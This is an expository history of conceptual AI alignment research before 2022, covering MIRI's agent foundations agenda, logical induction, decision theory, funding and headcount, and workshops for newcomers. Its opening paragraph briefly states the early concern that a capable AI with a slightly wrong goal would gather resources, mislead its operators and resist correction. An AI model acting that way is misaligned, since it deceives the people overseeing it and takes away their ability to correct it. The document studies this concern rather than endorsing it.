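# Newcomers to conceptual AI alignment research before 2022

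## Conceptual alignment research before 2022 and who did it

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people want. The first people to work on it worried mostly about systems that would reason better than humans. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to gather resources, mislead its operators and resist attempts to fix it.

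*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) was the first research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. It used "aligned" to describe a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a machine-learning agenda, addressed the more modest problem of creating agents that behave as their user intends. Researchers can check whether a game-playing program does this, whereas in 2014 they had no smarter-than-human system to check.

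Much of the early work therefore relied on argument and mathematics. Conceptual alignment research uses these to state and clarify the alignment problem, without experiments on trained AI systems, while empirical alignment research tests methods or hypotheses by experimenting on trained models. MIRI (2013) divided its open questions into "philosophy problems", which nobody could yet state precisely, such as how to extrapolate human values, and "math problems", which someone could already write down. It hoped that every philosophy problem would eventually become a math problem, as the idea of information did through Claude Shannon's work in 1948. By 2018 MIRI called this kind of progress "deconfusion", which meant making a topic clear enough that one can think about it without constantly talking nonsense. Its example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which an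 undergraduate can now handle.

Soares and Fallenstein argued for starting with theory because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how a highly intelligent system will behave out in the world. They gave the example of a genetic algorithm that the researchers Bird and Layzell had set to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers, a solution it would not have found in a simulation with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that a system's builders also need a formal account of what problem it should solve and why their design solves it. The account of the design has to wait until someone has a design, but they argued that work on the problem could start at once.

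Soares and Fallenstein used chess as their model. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play the game, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described chess as a search through a tree of moves. The tree is far too large to search in full, but his description made clear what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein granted that engineering has often run ahead of theory, but argued that some of the theory should come first where mistakes can cost lives. The weak point is the step from chess to general intelligence, because Shannon already had the rules of chess and general intelligence had no known equivalent. Whether mathematics about an ideal reasoner would apply to the learned systems that engineers were building remained in dispute for years, and in 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy mostly doubted that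 it would.

### The groups and their forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist and essayist, and two co-founders set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. From about 2006 it put most of its effort into outreach, including an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. By the spring of 2013 it had renamed itself MIRI, handed the conference to another organisation, and announced that it would do only research, with mathematics first.

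MIRI turned to mathematics partly because it expected able outsiders to take up well-stated problems. It reasoned that few people knew enough to contribute to research on AI strategy, and that others found it hard to catch up because so little of the analysis had been written up clearly, whereas a mathematician with the right background could quickly understand a precisely stated problem and might work on it without caring about AI. As evidence, MIRI noted that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearing on the institute's blog, but one comment is weak support for that prediction.

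The other early centre was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had directed since 2005. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, FHI and MIRI did almost all AI safety work in 2014. FHI worked mainly on macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale developments matter most for the long-run future and what people can do about them. Neither group paid much attention to deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which was already becoming the main approach in the rest of AI. In 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Students could write doctoral theses on alignment there, which they could not do at MIRI.

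Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, belonged to several of these circles. He worked with MIRI on probabilistic logic in 2012 and 2013 and advised Open Philanthropy on its 2016 review of MIRI. He then developed his own research programme at the AI company OpenAI around "amplification", a scheme for building a strong, trustworthy system in steps from weaker ones. MIRI published objections to it in 2018. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group.

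Much of this work never went to a journal. Some of it appeared on LessWrong, the community blog that Yudkowsky had founded. Some took place on a decision theory mailing list that grew out of a 2010 workshop, where most of the progress came from people outside MIRI, such as Wei Dai, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates MIRI's own Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to November 2014 and its replacement, the AI Alignment Forum, to October 2018. Outsiders could read nearly all of this work for free, at least until MIRI began keeping its results internal by default in 2018, but they did not get the verdict of a referee or an examiner.

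### What the Agent Foundations agenda asked

MIRI released its research agenda in December 2014 with six supporting papers. In July 2016 it changed the title to include "Agent Foundations", and the phrase became the usual name for MIRI's mathematical research on how an idealised reasoner should form beliefs, make decisions and trust its successors. For the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein picked problems that they thought were tractable, specific to alignment, unsafe to hand over to an AI, and uncrowded. Because hardly anyone studied these problems, newcomers had no supervisors, textbooks or settled idea of what a good answer looked like.

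Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. The agenda illustrates it with a box containing a complex machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner may know exactly how the machine works but lack the time to calculate which chute the ball will land in. Standard probability theory can't represent such a reasoner because it assumes that anyone who knows how the machine works also knows its output. Scott Garrabrant and his MIRI colleagues published the best-known result in this area, logical induction, in 2016.

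Decision theory studies what makes an action the best one available. The usual method is to compare what would happen under each option, but a deterministic program will take only one of them, and it is unclear what "would happen" means for the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gains by betraying the other, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose the program plays this game against an exact copy of itself. If it treats the copy's move as fixed, betrayal looks better, even though the copy must make the same move it does.

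Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the problem of how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. An agent that designs its own successor cannot check the successor's every move in advance, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, such as the soundness of its reasoning. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on such a system cannot prove that a successor using the same system reasons soundly. MIRI calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

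The term "embedded agency" came later, as a name for what these problems have in common. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller and can hold all of it in his head. Marcus Hutter's AIXI was already a good mathematical model of Alexei. It is an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold an accurate model of it in her head. She is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, may run into copies of herself, and can alter her own workings for better or worse.

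Demski and Garrabrant wanted a theory of Emmy as clear as Hutter's theory of Alexei. They placed logical uncertainty under the question of how Emmy can model a world bigger than she is, and Vingean reflection under the question of how she can safely delegate to something smarter. They also worried that Emmy's search for solutions may produce smaller agents inside her with goals different from hers, a problem the 2014 agenda had not treated as a separate topic.

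The 2014 agenda also covered corrigibility (building a system that accepts correction from its programmers) and value learning, but most of the workable questions Soares and Fallenstein found were about designing reliable reasoners.

### Experimental work in the same years

Alignment research before 2022 also included empirical work. In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers, several of them at Google and OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of failures that researchers could study in existing systems. MIRI saw a fair amount of overlap with its agendas. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, trained agents from human preferences. People compared pairs of short video clips, and the system learned a reward to aim for from those comparisons instead of using a hand-written score.

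In July 2016 MIRI also announced a second agenda, on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, which was to take about half of its research time. It cut that work back a year later, after two of the researchers behind it, Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, had left and a third, Andrew Critch, had gone on leave. Someone who wanted to work on alignment in 2017 but never took up agent foundations may have gone to DeepMind or to Russell's group instead.

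### Money and headcount

MIRI ended 2013 with five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. By the count in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, it had seven research fellows at the end of 2016 and was still the largest research group in the field. DeepMind's safety team was probably second. Open Philanthropy put MIRI's 2015 spending at $1.65 million, slightly more than its income. In 2018 MIRI spent just over $3.75 million and added three research staff. About $300,000 of the increase paid for securing and fitting out a new office, and a good deal more went on recruiting.

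The field around MIRI grew faster than MIRI did. AI Impacts puts total spending on AI safety at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some programme in the area. On these figures, MIRI's share of spending fell from about half in 2015 to roughly a quarter in 2016.

Counts of people are rougher. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a forum post from 2022, collects earlier guesses of about 30 full-time researchers in 2017, about 50 doing technical work in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. Its own count for 2022, made organisation by organisation, is 277 technical researchers, with a range from 99 to 558. The apparent tripling in a year probably overstates the field's growth, since the 2022 count includes about 80 people outside the listed organisations, among them independent writers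 on the Alignment Forum and participants in training programmes. The post concludes that 100 is the safer order of magnitude.

None of these estimates separates conceptual work from machine learning. The 2022 tally counts 22 researchers at MIRI, FHI and Christiano's Alignment Research Center combined, and not all of FHI's worked on theory. If independent researchers and some of CHAI's people are added, a rough guess is that a few dozen people were doing conceptual research at any one time before 2022.

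### Four ways of taking people in

A newcomer is someone who has done little or no alignment research, regardless of age or standing in other fields. For example, a logic professor who encounters the Löbian obstacle for the first time is a newcomer to it. Absorbing newcomers means turning interested people into researchers whose work others in the field use.

To absorb newcomers, a field has to attract readers and applicants, train them until they can follow the existing work and see its limits, get useful work from them, and keep them. People who complain that the conceptual field absorbed too few newcomers often conflate these four steps, but success at one does not guarantee success at the next. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, wrote in *2013 in Review* that the year's workshops had introduced many researchers to the programme and identified potential hires, but had led to less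 independent work than he had hoped. The departures of 2017 were a failure to keep people, and a heavy loss for a group that had seven research fellows the winter before.

All four steps worked for Nate Soares, who taught himself mathematics from a reading list on MIRI's website, attended a workshop in 2013 and joined the staff in March 2014. He wrote the agenda with Fallenstein that year and became executive director in 2015. His career shows that the path existed, but not how often people completed it.

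Whether the field took in few newcomers depends on the comparison. MIRI had only one researcher on staff before it hired several more in early 2014, so its research staff grew several times over. But the new hires were a small fraction of the thousands of people who, by MIRI's own account, had read its introductory papers.

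## Why the problems gave beginners little to do

Research on logical uncertainty, the problem of how sure to be about things one has not had time to work out, led to one of MIRI's best-known results. Scott Garrabrant, who found the central idea, later published an account, with dates, of how he got there. The problem and his account show the difficulties a newcomer to agent foundations faced.

### A probability for a digit of pi

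A sensible person would put the probability that some very distant digit of pi is a 7 at about 1/10, since nobody has computed that digit or knows a shortcut for finding it.

That answer breaks a rule of probability theory: if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, the claim follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be just as certain about the digit. If the digit is not a 7, by the same argument the probability must be 0. A reasoner who follows the rule must therefore give every theorem probability 1, including theorems whose shortest proofs would take longer than the age of the universe to write down. The statistician I. J. Good noticed this problem as early as 1950.

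It was much less clear what should replace the rule. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described the lack of a clear standard for a satisfactory solution as a major obstacle. People who worked on the problem tended to list properties that a good reasoner should have, and the paper collects seventeen of them. Some are very easy to meet. A program can start every sentence at probability 0, search through all possible proofs and raise a sentence to 1 when it finds a proof. In the long run it gives probability 1 to exactly the theorems, but it gives no useful estimate for a theorem before it finds the proof.

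Other properties that sound reasonable cannot all hold together. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed that as a reasoner checks more and more cases of a general law, its confidence in the law should approach certainty. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can do this while also staying roughly consistent and never becoming certain of something without proof. A newcomer who tried to satisfy all these properties would have been looking for a method that cannot exist.

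### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices. For every sentence of arithmetic, they imagined a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day the reasoner posts its prices, while a slow but reliable process proves theorems in the background. On day n, the traders, which are computer programs, can look at all the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell. The time each trader spends working out its strategy may grow no faster than some polynomial in n, the usual standard for "efficient" in computer science.

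A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Each day, its holdings have some value in each scenario that the theorems proved so far don't rule out. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. From then on, the trader pays 50 cents a day for a share worth $1. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

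In the pi example, the nth claim is that a certain digit is a 7, and each new claim concerns a digit vastly further out. About a tenth of these claims are true. If the reasoner keeps pricing each new claim at 0.05, a trader who buys one share in each of 1,000 claims pays $50 and eventually collects about $100. If the price stays at 0.15, the trader can sell the shares instead, taking in $150 and paying out about $100. It can repeat either trade forever, and it can limit its possible losses by waiting for old bets to settle before making many new ones. A logical inductor can't keep either price, so the price of each new claim has to approach 0.10. Once the slow process works out a particular digit, the price of that claim goes to 0 or 1.

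The theorem assumes that no efficient method can pick out in advance a set of claims that are true more or less often than the rest. That is plausible for the digits of pi, but nobody has proved it.

It was not obvious that such prices exist, because traders react to the prices and the prices must account for those reactions. For example, the sentence "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders should buy it, and false at 50 cents or above, so they should sell. A trader who switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would want to trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so that a trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adds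 more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the large trader would make no trades.

"Logical Induction" presents an algorithm designed to meet only two of seventeen desired properties, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proves that ten more follow. The algorithm fails Gaifman's requirement and is far too slow to use. The paper calls it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because its guarantees hold only in the limit or after a very long time.

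### What a beginner could have done

Once the criterion was available, a good mathematics student had plenty to do. To prove that logical inductors have some property, one imagines a market without it and designs a trader that would get rich there. The simplest example is the proof that prices settle down. If the price of a sentence kept dropping below 40 cents and climbing above 60 cents forever, a trader who bought at the low price and sold at the high one would make at least 20 cents on every swing, so the prices of a logical inductor can't behave like that. Another short argument covers a set of sentences of which exactly one must be true. If their prices add up to more than $1, a trader can sell one share of each, pay out exactly $1 in the end, and keep the difference.

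These sketches are not quite correct, because their traders switch abruptly between buying and selling. Replacing them with continuous traders takes more care than insight. The full paper has about fifty pages of appendices, mostly proofs, which a student could have checked or tried to shorten.

Explaining existing results was less open to beginners than it looks. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gave a shorter account of logical induction without the full proofs, and an able student could probably have written much of it. Explaining why anyone should want the result was harder. Nate Soares, writing for MIRI in 2018, apologised that his papers for academic venues did "a pretty bad job" of saying what he had been confused about beforehand. He also kept meeting people who had tried to infer the motivation from some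 of MIRI's papers and got it badly wrong. A newcomer working from the papers was unlikely to explain their purpose better than he had.

All of these jobs depended on having the criterion. In 2014 a beginner could not design traders, because nobody working on the problem at MIRI had yet thought of using a market this way. The main idea dated from the 1930s, when philosophers began arguing that sensible beliefs are those that no bookmaker can exploit with a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses the bettor money whatever happens. But a bookmaker can do this to anyone who has missed a logical fact, so Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 called for a weaker standard. There was still no precise version of that standard from which the other properties followed.

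### Three years of partial goals

Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* (2018) begins in June 2013 with his first LessWrong post. Around then he was working on a proposal to repeatedly find a set of sentences whose probabilities should add up to 1 but don't, and shift those probabilities slightly. That December he described it to Demski, who he thought was just a smart person at his local LessWrong meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the same problem, and he said the proposal was either wrong or equivalent to one he already had. Garrabrant writes that Demski was right and had the better version.

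In April 2014 the two started the first of the MIRIx groups, which met locally to work on MIRI's problems. They later gave up on the proposal because of how it updated probabilities after certain observations. Garrabrant had still not contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop. He and Demski visited MIRI in August 2014 and talked with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano, partly about what probability to give a claim about a distant digit.

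Soon afterwards Garrabrant set his group a much narrower task, which he called the Benford test. In many rapidly growing sequences, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1, a pattern known as Benford's law. He wanted an algorithm that would learn to give the right probability that a number in such a sequence begins with a 1, even when the number was too large to calculate. The group worked on it for about six months and repeatedly failed. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed, though he considered it "really hacky and ugly", and he became a MIRI contractor to write it up.

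That algorithm did well on sequences that look random, but it did not obviously settle on a probability for any single sentence. Demski's method did settle, but it did not do well on random-looking sequences. Garrabrant set out to get both properties in one method. In July 2015 he defined an intermediate target, "inductive coherence", which he could not reach. Fallenstein reached it a couple of months later by modifying Demski's method. In January 2016 Garrabrant solved a harder version of the Benford test with a lemma that Jessica Taylor had proved for a different purpose.

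In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant saw that both goals were special cases of the condition that no gambler with limited starting money should be able to win an unlimited amount by betting against the reasoner's probabilities. Some gamblers can beat a reasoner that fails the Benford test, and others can beat one whose probabilities never become consistent. Taylor pointed out that continuity would make the construction work, and she and Garrabrant proved the core of it that same day. Garrabrant and his colleagues spent the next six months tidying the theory.

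Each of the two partial goals led to a paper in 2016. One was on inductive coherence. The other, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), contains little about logic. It treats the prediction of huge computations as a problem in online learning, an established branch of machine-learning theory in which a program makes one prediction after another and learns from the outcomes. The problem is unusual because the outcomes take longer and longer to arrive.

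The paper shows why this breaks the usual way of scoring forecasters, which is to add up their errors. Suppose forecasters must predict a series of fair coins, the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on. They learn how each coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. A sensible forecaster always answers 50% and loses a quarter of a point each time. A gambler who always answers "heads" loses either nothing or a full point. The latest coin always accounts for more than nine-tenths of the predictions so far. If it lands heads, the gambler's average loss is under a tenth of a point, well below the sensible forecaster's quarter. When a later coin lands tails, the gambler falls far behind again.

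Comparing total error therefore never shows which forecaster is better. Garrabrant and colleagues solved this by comparing forecasters only on a series of predictions, each made after the forecasters had learned the result of the one before. Their algorithm eventually matches the best possible forecaster if that forecaster is among those it can copy, but they call their bounds on how long this takes very weak.

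So the work could be divided to some extent. Fallenstein and Taylor each supplied a piece without seeing the whole solution, and anyone could understand one target, the Benford test, and check an answer against it. But Garrabrant chose the targets, and he could do so because he had been thinking about the whole problem for years. The targets were also hard. A local group spent half a year on the first without success, and Fallenstein and Taylor, who supplied later pieces, were already MIRI researchers. The person who succeeded wrote this account two years later, and groups that failed had less reason to write about their attempts.

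### A field without shared frames

John Wentworth, who had left a data science job in late 2018 and become an independent researcher, called alignment "preparadigmatic" in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). The word refers to a field whose members do not yet agree on problems, methods and standards of success, a stage Thomas Kuhn described in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Wentworth argued that the field lacked both answers and the right frames for thinking about the problems, so finding those frames was a central part of the job.

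Wentworth quoted Kuhn on physical optics before Newton, when writers on light had no common body of belief to build on. Each felt obliged to start again from the foundations and was fairly free to choose which experiments to explain. Their books often addressed rival schools as much as nature. Wentworth said someone entering alignment would likewise need their own agenda and would have to spend a lot of effort explaining why they had chosen it. He thought the most common mistake among people trying to enter was having no view of what the main obstacles were. He also passed on the researcher Adam Shimi's remark that most people who try to go where no one has gone end up in the most obvious direction, where everyone else has already been.

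Wentworth presented this as an attraction because he was writing for people who want to choose their own direction. But it is a serious obstacle for someone who hopes to start with a small, well-defined task.

The history of logical induction fits his account fairly well. Researchers shared a problem that philosophers had written about for decades, but they had no agreed standard for an answer. After MIRI acquired a standard in 2016, follow-up work came more easily. MIRI's 2018 review lists a result by Sam Eisenstat that used logical inductors on the problem of trusting one's successors, a game-theoretic analysis of logical inductors, and posts by a summer intern, Alex Appel, on resource-limited versions of MIRI's tools.

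The improvement was limited, however. Garrabrant had predicted "modest" progress for 2018 in the area that includes logical uncertainty, but afterwards he rated the public results "limited", the lowest grade he gave that year (MIRI kept more of its work private than he had expected). Researchers had not settled on a framework either. Eisenstat also showed that ordinary Bayesian probability could solve one of the basic problems that had led researchers to abandon Bayesian methods for logical induction.

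A strong objection to this explanation is that departments of pure mathematics and theoretical computer science take on doctoral students every year to work on abstract, unsolved questions. If a 24-year-old can write a thesis in algebraic geometry, it is hard to see why abstraction and open questions should have kept people out of agent foundations.

The problems themselves probably gave beginners enough to do, but few people could guide their work. In an established field, a supervisor can choose a question that is neither trivial nor hopeless, recognise an answer, and know who else will want it. A student of algebraic geometry, for example, does not have to justify the field. Until 2016 hardly anyone could do all of this for logical uncertainty. Someone could pose a precise question about assigning probabilities to sentences, but only a handful of people understood the alignment problem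 as a whole well enough to judge whether the answer would matter.

At least some of MIRI's problems could probably have been divided into projects for students. The paper on delayed feedback leaves open the problem of finding an algorithm that matches the best available forecaster even when none of the forecasters is optimal. That would suit a thesis in learning theory, and a student could have worked on it without any opinion about AI risk. Students may have lacked an incentive to take it on rather than a clear question. In MIRI's 2018 update, Soares complained that no AI venue would suit a paper whose message was that the researchers had become a little less confused about something. A doctoral student who needs publications has good reason to avoid such a field, even if its questions are clear.

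Kuhn's example also raises a difficulty for Wentworth's use of it. The early writers on optics belonged to schools, and a school can train pupils in its own methods even while its rivals reject them. MIRI was something like a school, with a research agenda, a vocabulary and a reading list. To explain why it took in so few people, one has to look at whom it thought it could use and how many teachers it had, rather than at disagreement across the wider field.

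### A relatively atypical breed of mathematician

MIRI put more emphasis on the kind of researcher it needed. When it described its new research directions in 2018, it said it had previously known how to speed up its research only with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". It had also needed an extremely close fit in research taste, the judgement researchers use to choose questions and sense which approaches are promising.

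Logical induction gives some idea of what was unusual about these researchers. Garrabrant drew on mathematical logic, the philosophy of betting and belief, the theory of efficient computation, and "sleeping experts", a learning-theory method in which hypotheses can skip some rounds of prediction. Few mathematicians know all four, and fewer would spend three years on a question with no obvious journal to publish the answer.

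In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know how to train others to notice deadly difficulties on their own, without someone arguing them into it. He also doubted that money would help. He argued that famous talents from other fields had proved themselves where researchers soon find out whether a result is good, and that they might not do equally great work without that feedback.

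Both statements come from people who had spent years choosing and working with researchers, so they deserve some weight. But neither gives numbers, and it is hard to say how many capable people MIRI never noticed. Garrabrant's case counts somewhat against the view that suitable people hardly existed. He worked on one of MIRI's central problems for months before he had any contact with it, and he met his main collaborator by accident at a social meetup.

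Recruitment may also be part of the explanation. Wentworth observed that the causes favoured by effective altruists, including alignment, had drawn mostly on undergraduates, who had no career to leave and would work for little money. But a lot of alignment research benefits from broad technical knowledge, which takes years to build, and few 20-year-olds know four areas of mathematics, however talented they are.

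MIRI's change of direction is the best evidence that the problems limited what beginners could do. The new work involved writing software to test ideas, and MIRI said it gave researchers more guideposts than agent foundations had. MIRI relaxed its demand for a close match in taste and said it could use excellent engineers from many backgrounds. Applicants did not need a doctorate, earlier research experience or "a 1-in-a-million test score". The supply of talent can hardly have changed much since 2014, but by MIRI's account the work had changed and many more people could do it. This suggests that much of the shortage of suitable researchers came from the state of the problems. The evidence is not conclusive, because MIRI was forecasting how useful new staff would be, and most of the work stayed private.

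MIRI's idea of deconfusion supports the same conclusion. Once someone has made an idea clear, less gifted people can learn it, as they did with infinity. Soares also gave the example of Michael Faraday, whose understanding of electromagnetism filled hundreds of pages of notes until James Clerk Maxwell put it into a few equations. On this view, it takes exceptional people to produce a frame, but many more can work within it afterwards, so rare talent and missing frames seem to be largely the same explanation for why beginners had little to do.

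### Too few teachers, and what MIRI wrote instead

A beginner does not need to see the whole problem if a good supervisor does. But MIRI had a single researcher at the end of 2013 and seven research fellows three years later. If each of the seven had taken on two students, they would have supervised only fourteen people and had much less time for research. MIRI's researchers also worked without much outside guidance, and Open Philanthropy's 2016 review compared the institute's output to that of an unsupervised graduate student.

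Garrabrant's progress was quite closely tied to his contact with other researchers. Demski recognised the proposal as a weaker version of his own, and the two later worked out together what was wrong with it. The Benford test came soon after the visit to MIRI, and the idea of inductive coherence came during a MIRI summer programme. None of these researchers formally supervised him, but they could quickly tell him when an idea was old or mistaken.

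Newcomers who posted work online could not count on feedback. Wentworth wrote that many experienced researchers ignored most posts they did not find promising, partly because explaining what is wrong with an idea takes a lot of work and partly because there were too many posts to read. So a newcomer who heard nothing could not tell whether researchers had rejected the idea or never read it. Wentworth advised newcomers to message people directly and ask for feedback, which made a reply much more likely.

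This evidence consists of one career and a few remarks, with no comparison between newcomers who had a supervisor and similar newcomers who did not. Supervision would also have had a drawback in Wentworth's view, since he wanted people who were not committed to senior researchers' strategies.

MIRI tried to make up for the shortage of teachers with written material. Shortly before the Agent Foundations agenda came out in 2014, it published a guide by Soares that recommended textbooks and papers for each of its research topics, replacing an older list of courses by Louie Helm. Soares warned readers that the work was much more like pure mathematics than software engineering or practical machine learning, because MIRI was then looking for solutions in simplified settings. In a LessWrong discussion of the guide, he explained that he had included only what readers directly needed to understand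 MIRI's active research, whereas Helm had listed anything that seemed useful or somewhat relevant. The guide therefore included no textbook on AI. Readers could use it to catch up with what MIRI knew, but they still had to find a first problem themselves.

Garrabrant's *Fixed Point Exercises* (2018) came closer to teaching, as he wrote them to introduce people to the main ideas and tools of agent foundations. A fixed point is a value that a function leaves unchanged. The proof that logical inductors exist relies on one, a set of prices that the traders' reaction does not move, and the self-referring sentences in Gödel's theorems are fixed points of another kind. The exercises had right answers, so readers could check their understanding without asking anyone at MIRI. In 2019 MIRI wrote the *Alignment Research Field Guide* for MIRIx groups, about how a small group can do research together.

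The evidence that any of this worked is mostly anecdotal. One clear success is Soares, who taught himself from an earlier MIRI reading list before he joined. MIRI named the exercises among the 2018 publications it expected to be most useful, but that was a prediction. Its advice to prospective staff that year suggests it did not expect reading to be enough. MIRI warned that even people who eventually found its outlook convincing often thought it weird or wrong at first, and changed their minds only after months or years of exposure. Besides books, it recommended workshops or spending time with people in or near MIRI.

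## Research workshops and summer programmes

From 2012, MIRI's few researchers invited people to join them for a weekend, a week or longer. Newcomers could catch up from a reading list, but in person the researchers could also tell them whether their ideas were already known, mistaken or worth another year of work. These visits became the usual route onto MIRI's research staff.

### Invited workshops, 2012 to 2016

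The first Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection, in November 2012, had four participants: Yudkowsky, Christiano, and Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff from Google. According to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, a public list of events and attendees, they found a loophole in the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. They showed that a reasoner can still assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right to within any margin of error, however small. Their proof shows that such an assignment exists but not how to construct one.

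Twelve people attended the second workshop, which lasted three weeks in April 2013. One group worked on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. Suppose a program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and betrays it otherwise. Two copies of this program will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be "both programs cooperate". If S had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this, so it can also prove S, and both programs cooperate.

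This version assumes that the programs can search for proofs without limit. Andrew Critch, one of the twelve, later proved that programs with limited resources can cooperate in the same way. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) lists this result among that year's advances.

The other workshops of 2013 each lasted a week. Sawin and Demski's proof about the limits of learning general laws came out of the July workshop. The September workshop was about decision theory, and participants spent part of it trying to make vague questions well-posed. Ramana Kumar came to the field through the November workshop, in Oxford. He was a computer scientist at Cambridge who already worked with theorem provers, programs that check every step of a proof. In 2015 he and Benya Fallenstein used a theorem prover to show that each reasoning system in an infinite chain can trust the next, so long as no system can hand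 a task on forever. This partly solved the Löbian obstacle.

Most of the visitors were like Kumar in that respect. They were new to alignment, as nearly everyone was, but they came from places such as Princeton, MIT and Google and already knew a good deal of mathematics or computer science. Across the five workshops of 2013, the rosters show 34 different people from outside MIRI filling 50 places. At least six of the 34 later joined its research staff: Fallenstein, Soares, Critch, Demski, Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor. (One copy of MIRI's *Research Workshops* repeats the July names under April 2013, so anyone who repeats the count needs the corrected roster.)

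About one in six is a high rate, but the visits did not always lead quickly to a job. Fallenstein and Soares joined MIRI within about a year. LaVictoire, Taylor and Critch all attended the April 2013 workshop but did not become research fellows until 2015.

After 2013 the series became less useful to beginners. Everyone at the May 2014 and August 2016 workshops had attended before, as had most people at the November 2016 workshop. MIRI used these events to do research with people it already knew.

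### Six weekends in 2015

Between May and August 2015, MIRI held a separate series of six workshops for newcomers. According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), they were meant to introduce interested researchers to the field's open problems. Each lasted three days and covered one topic from the Agent Foundations agenda. Yudkowsky, Soares, Fallenstein and LaVictoire, who made up almost all of MIRI's research staff at the time, attended all six workshops and so spent 18 days each on them.

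The rosters list 40 outside visitors, and no name appears twice.

| Dates in 2015 | Topic | Visitors | Later worked for MIRI | Later prominent in machine-learning safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 May | Decision theory | 5 | Garrabrant, Eisenstat | – |
| 29–31 May | Logical uncertainty | 7 | Kosoy | Jacob Hilton |
| 12–14 June | Decision theory | 7 | – | Jan Leike, Victoria Krakovna |
| 26–28 June | Vingean reflection | 7 | Demski | – |
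| 7–9 August | Logical uncertainty | 7 | – | – |
| 28–30 August | Decision theory | 7 | – | Owain Evans |

Three of the 40 joined the research staff: Garrabrant, Demski and Sam Eisenstat. A fourth, Vanessa Kosoy, became a research associate, and from 2015 MIRI paid her to work on its problems remotely.

Even that overstates how useful the weekends were for finding new people. Demski had attended the July 2013 workshop. Garrabrant had been working on logical uncertainty for two years and already had an algorithm that passed the Benford test. He, Demski and two other visitors, Siddharth Bhaskar and Evan Lloyd, wrote the paper on that algorithm with two others. Of the three later staff members, only Eisenstat had no obvious earlier tie.

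Several factors may explain why the rate was lower than in 2013. The events were shorter, and MIRI drew participants from a wider pool. It had also already hired several of the strongest people in its circle. MIRI could hire only a limited number of people in any case, and its whole research team numbered six at the end of 2015.

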